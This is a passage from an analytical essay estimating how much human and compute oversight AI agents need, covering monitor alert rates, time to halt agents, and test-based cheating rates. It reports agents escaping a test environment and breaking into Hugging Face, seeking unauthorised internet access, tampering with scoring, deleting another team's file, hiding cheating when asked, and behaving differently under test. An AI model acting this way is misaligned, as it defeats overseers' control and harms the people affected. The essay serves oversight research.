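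Claude Code avoids this by sending most alarms back to the agent, which gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. It calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. At about half a false alarm per hour, an agent would take about 40 hours to collect 20. This requires very little human attention, but nobody looks at most of the blocked actions. The system has probably improved since that test. Willison, discussing newer results in August 2026, pointed out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

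OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer alerts than one per 100 agent-hours. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reports that the company checked tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations needed human review, and none reached the highest level of severity. Even if there were only 10 million runs, each lasting ten minutes, that is about one alert per 1,700 agent-hours. At that rate, 10 million agent-hours a day would need about 125 reviewers, compared with 2,100 at one alert per 100 agent-hours.

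A small number of alerts can mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. LLMBase reports that many of the 1,000 alerts from OpenAI's monitor came from deliberate tests. It also reports that the monitor flagged every conversation that employees had reported, plus others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both employees and the monitor missed. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real use.

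Tests in which experts check the results suggest that no single method catches all cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that five leading models had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not disclose this when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Examining the models' written reasoning also missed some cases, so AISI has people check the runs before it publishes results (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

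### Coverage and cost

A good monitor is no help with agents that it doesn't check. Roughly,

> share of harmful cases stopped = share of work monitored × share caught × share stopped in time

In an invented example, if 50% of agents were monitored, monitors caught 83% of the harmful cases among them, and 90% of the caught cases were stopped, then 37% of all harmful cases would be stopped. Raising the share caught from 83% to 95% would increase this only to 43%, while raising the share monitored from 50% to 90% would increase it to 67%. Extending an imperfect monitor to more agents can therefore do more good than improving it.

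OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all runs in which models used tools. The company expanded its monitoring after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November it was monitoring all internal use of its most advanced models with tools and most use by customers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

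No comparable worldwide figure exists. Developers can monitor agents that run on their own servers, but not agents that run open-weight models on other people's machines. Those agents are monitored only if whoever runs them has set up a monitor.

Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. To limit the extra computing, the monitoring system starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, and uses more compute-intensive models only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds.

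The world has enough chips to monitor all the agents in the worked estimate. Running them would take about 29,000 GB300s, so monitoring them all at OpenAI's rate would take around 6,000 more.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. An agent-hour of 10 million tokens costs between $1.20 and $10, so a monitor that adds 20% to the cost adds $0.24 to $2. A five-minute review by someone who costs $30 an hour comes to $2.50. For expensive models, a monitor costs nearly as much as this review. However, the monitor processes everything the agent did, while a person could read only about 4% of what the agent wrote. Cheaper monitors exist, but providers that compete on price have a reason to leave monitoring out unless customers or regulators ask for it.

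### How long it takes to stop an agent

Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters, but the time available can be short. In August, OpenAI's target was to issue an alert within half an hour of its monitors detecting something worrying. An agent running at 128 steps an hour takes 64 steps in that time. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

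In a September case, most of the delay in stopping an agent came after a person had begun checking it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agent, which was in training, gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job until 2.5 hours had passed. At the same pace, one agent would take about 320 steps in that time, and a group of 10,000 would take 3.2 million.

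Once OpenAI decides to stop a research model, it can now do so much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research workload that runs a model, and that output also stops if the system fails. In 35 seconds, one agent would take one or two steps, and 10,000 agents would take about 12,500 in total.

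But the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started checking, and a faster halt would have saved only the time spent carrying out the decision. The system also can't stop an agent that a customer runs on another company's model, because it covers OpenAI's research.

Fast responses also require spare staff. The 2,100 reviewers calculated earlier would always be busy, so new cases would wait whenever several arrived together. If reviewers spent 70% of their time on cases, the work would require about 3,000 of them, with enough working nights and weekends.

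### Why exposure matters

Safety researchers in fields such as aviation divide accidents by hours or distance traveled. The same approach works for agents:

> expected incidents = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour

At an invented rate of one serious incident per million unsupervised agent-hours, 10 million hours a day would produce ten incidents a day. Across the range of the estimate, there would be between 5 and 110 a day.

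A list of incidents can't show whether agents are becoming safer without a figure for the hours they ran. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. If the number of listed incidents doubled in a year while agent-hours grew tenfold, the rate per hour would fall to a fifth, provided the same share of incidents reached the list each year. The list also can't give an absolute rate, because most incidents probably never become public.

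The rate per hour is even less certain than the number of hours. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

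| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, but the top of the range for agent-hours is only 22 times the bottom. The number of incidents could therefore depend more on which models people use than on how long the agents run.

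### Why test rates are not field rates

Multiplying these percentages by real agent runs would give absurd results, because testers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting, and most real tasks probably offer less opportunity. If an average run lasts six minutes, 10 million agent-hours contain 100 million runs. At Gray Swan's rates, agents would cheat between 800,000 and 63 million times a day. If only one real run in a thousand resembled a test scenario, the range would fall to between 800 and 63,000.

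Real use at OpenAI also suggests a much lower rate. OpenAI had about 1,000 alerts in at least 10 million runs, which is at most about one in 10,000, or one-eightieth of Gray Swan's lowest rate. The two rates measure different things, because OpenAI counted only alerts serious enough for human review and used earlier models. Still, the gap is too large to treat a test percentage as a forecast of the rate in real use.

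Results also vary between tests. 茄子 reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. The other two OpenAI models had rates of 12.6% and 11.4%, while Anthropic's two had 9.1% and 7.8%. In Gray Swan's test, however, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because the model versions were different and AISI counted actions such as searching the internet for existing answers.

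Even within one test, the count depends on how well the testers detect cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures reflect what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses.

Test results are more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates. If a company switches to a model that cheats a tenth as often across many kinds of test, it can reasonably expect fewer problems in its own work, though not necessarily a tenth as many. To estimate the number of problems per hour, the company would need to check a random sample of real runs closely enough to find what its monitor misses.

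### Objections to counting hours

Anthropic's February study found that most agent actions carried little risk and that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk, installing fixes on live websites 3.6, and sending meeting reminders 1.7. Critics of a total for agent hours can cite these findings to argue that most of the hours hardly matter, but Anthropic warns that its averages can hide a few deployments with both high risk and high autonomy.

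A related objection is that the most dangerous agents may be inside the laboratories. Agents run by laboratory employees probably account for only about 1% of the world's agent-hours. Yet OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the main model involved was one the company did not plan to release. Fortune (2026) reports evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed. Research agents may lack the safety training and reviews that come before release, and they may work in groups of thousands.

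Both objections are convincing against using the total alone, but they also show what to do with it. Analysts can divide the hours by kind of work and weight each kind by what the agents have access to and how much harm a mistake could do:

> weighted exposure = sum of (hours × access × consequence)

The following example uses invented hours and weights.

| Kind of work | Hours a day | Access | Consequence | Share of hours | Share of weighted exposure |
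|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and routine checks | 5 million | 1 | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| Coding on private copies | 4.5 million | 2 | 2 | 45% | 31% |
| Live systems and payments | 0.4 million | 8 | 8 | 4% | 44% |
| Research inside laboratories | 0.1 million | 10 | 10 | 1% | 17% |

Here 5% of the hours make up about 60% of the weighted exposure. Reviewing only those 500,000 hours, at five minutes each, would take about 5,200 people, compared with 104,000 for all 10 million.

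The weights are the least reliable part of this calculation. If the consequence score for laboratory research were 1,000 instead of 10, that work would make up 95% of the exposure and the other three rows would barely matter. Weighting can show, but not settle, disagreement about whether research agents could cause a catastrophe, and that disagreement will change the result by far more than the error in agent-hours.

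A more optimistic objection is that if monitoring takes a fixed share of computing power, it can grow as fast as the agents do, so a shortage of human reviewers need not matter. This is largely right for routine checking, where no other method could keep up.

That argument is less convincing for cases that need human judgment. If agent-hours grow tenfold in a year and monitors keep flagging one case per 100 agent-hours, the number of reviewers must also grow tenfold. To keep the number of reviewers the same, monitors would have to flag only one case per 1,000 agent-hours without missing more of the important ones. Missed cases also grow tenfold if the miss rate stays the same. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same blind spots, so running more copies of it would add little protection. Companies can reduce this problem by combining different models and having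 people audit random samples, but both add to the cost.

### Who could use the number

Agent-hours are growing about tenfold a year, so an estimate that is ten times too low is about as far off as an accurate estimate from a year ago. An error of that size doesn't matter for a decision that would still make sense after another year of growth.

| User | Use | Does it tolerate a tenfold error? |
|---|---|---|
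| Regulators | Deciding whether large providers need automated monitoring | Yes |
| Regulators | Setting the size of an office that handles incident reports | No |
| Insurers | Judging whether one faulty model could cause losses for many clients at once | Partly |
| Insurers | Setting a client's premium | No |
| Incident investigators | Checking whether a large rise in incidents could come from growth in use | Only if the error stays about the same |
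| Incident investigators | Comparing the safety of two companies | No |
| Laboratories | Deciding whether to develop monitors that need less human attention | Yes |
| Laboratories | Scheduling reviewers | No |

Regulators have the most immediate use for a rough figure. CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills requiring AI developers to adopt frameworks for reducing risk. The Illinois bill also requires developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and undergo an annual independent audit. A world estimate is enough to show that auditors can't read everything and should test monitors and samples instead. Regulators can't use it to predict how many failure reports they will receive, because the rate of critical failures is also unknown.

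An insurer's expected loss on a client is the client's agent-hours multiplied by the incidents per hour and the average cost of an incident. A tenfold error in hours would make the premium ten times too high or too low, so the insurer should take the hours from the client's own logs. The world total matters mainly for correlated losses. If a popular model developed a fault, thousands of clients could make claims at once, and the insurer would need to know roughly how much of the world's agent work depended on that model.

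To calculate an incident rate, investigators need agent-hours from the same company, product and period as the incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Whether six is many or few depends on how many hours the agents ran and how thoroughly the company searched. If a competitor published three reports, readers would need both companies' agent-hours and monitoring coverage to judge whose agents were safer, because a company that monitors more closely may report more incidents.
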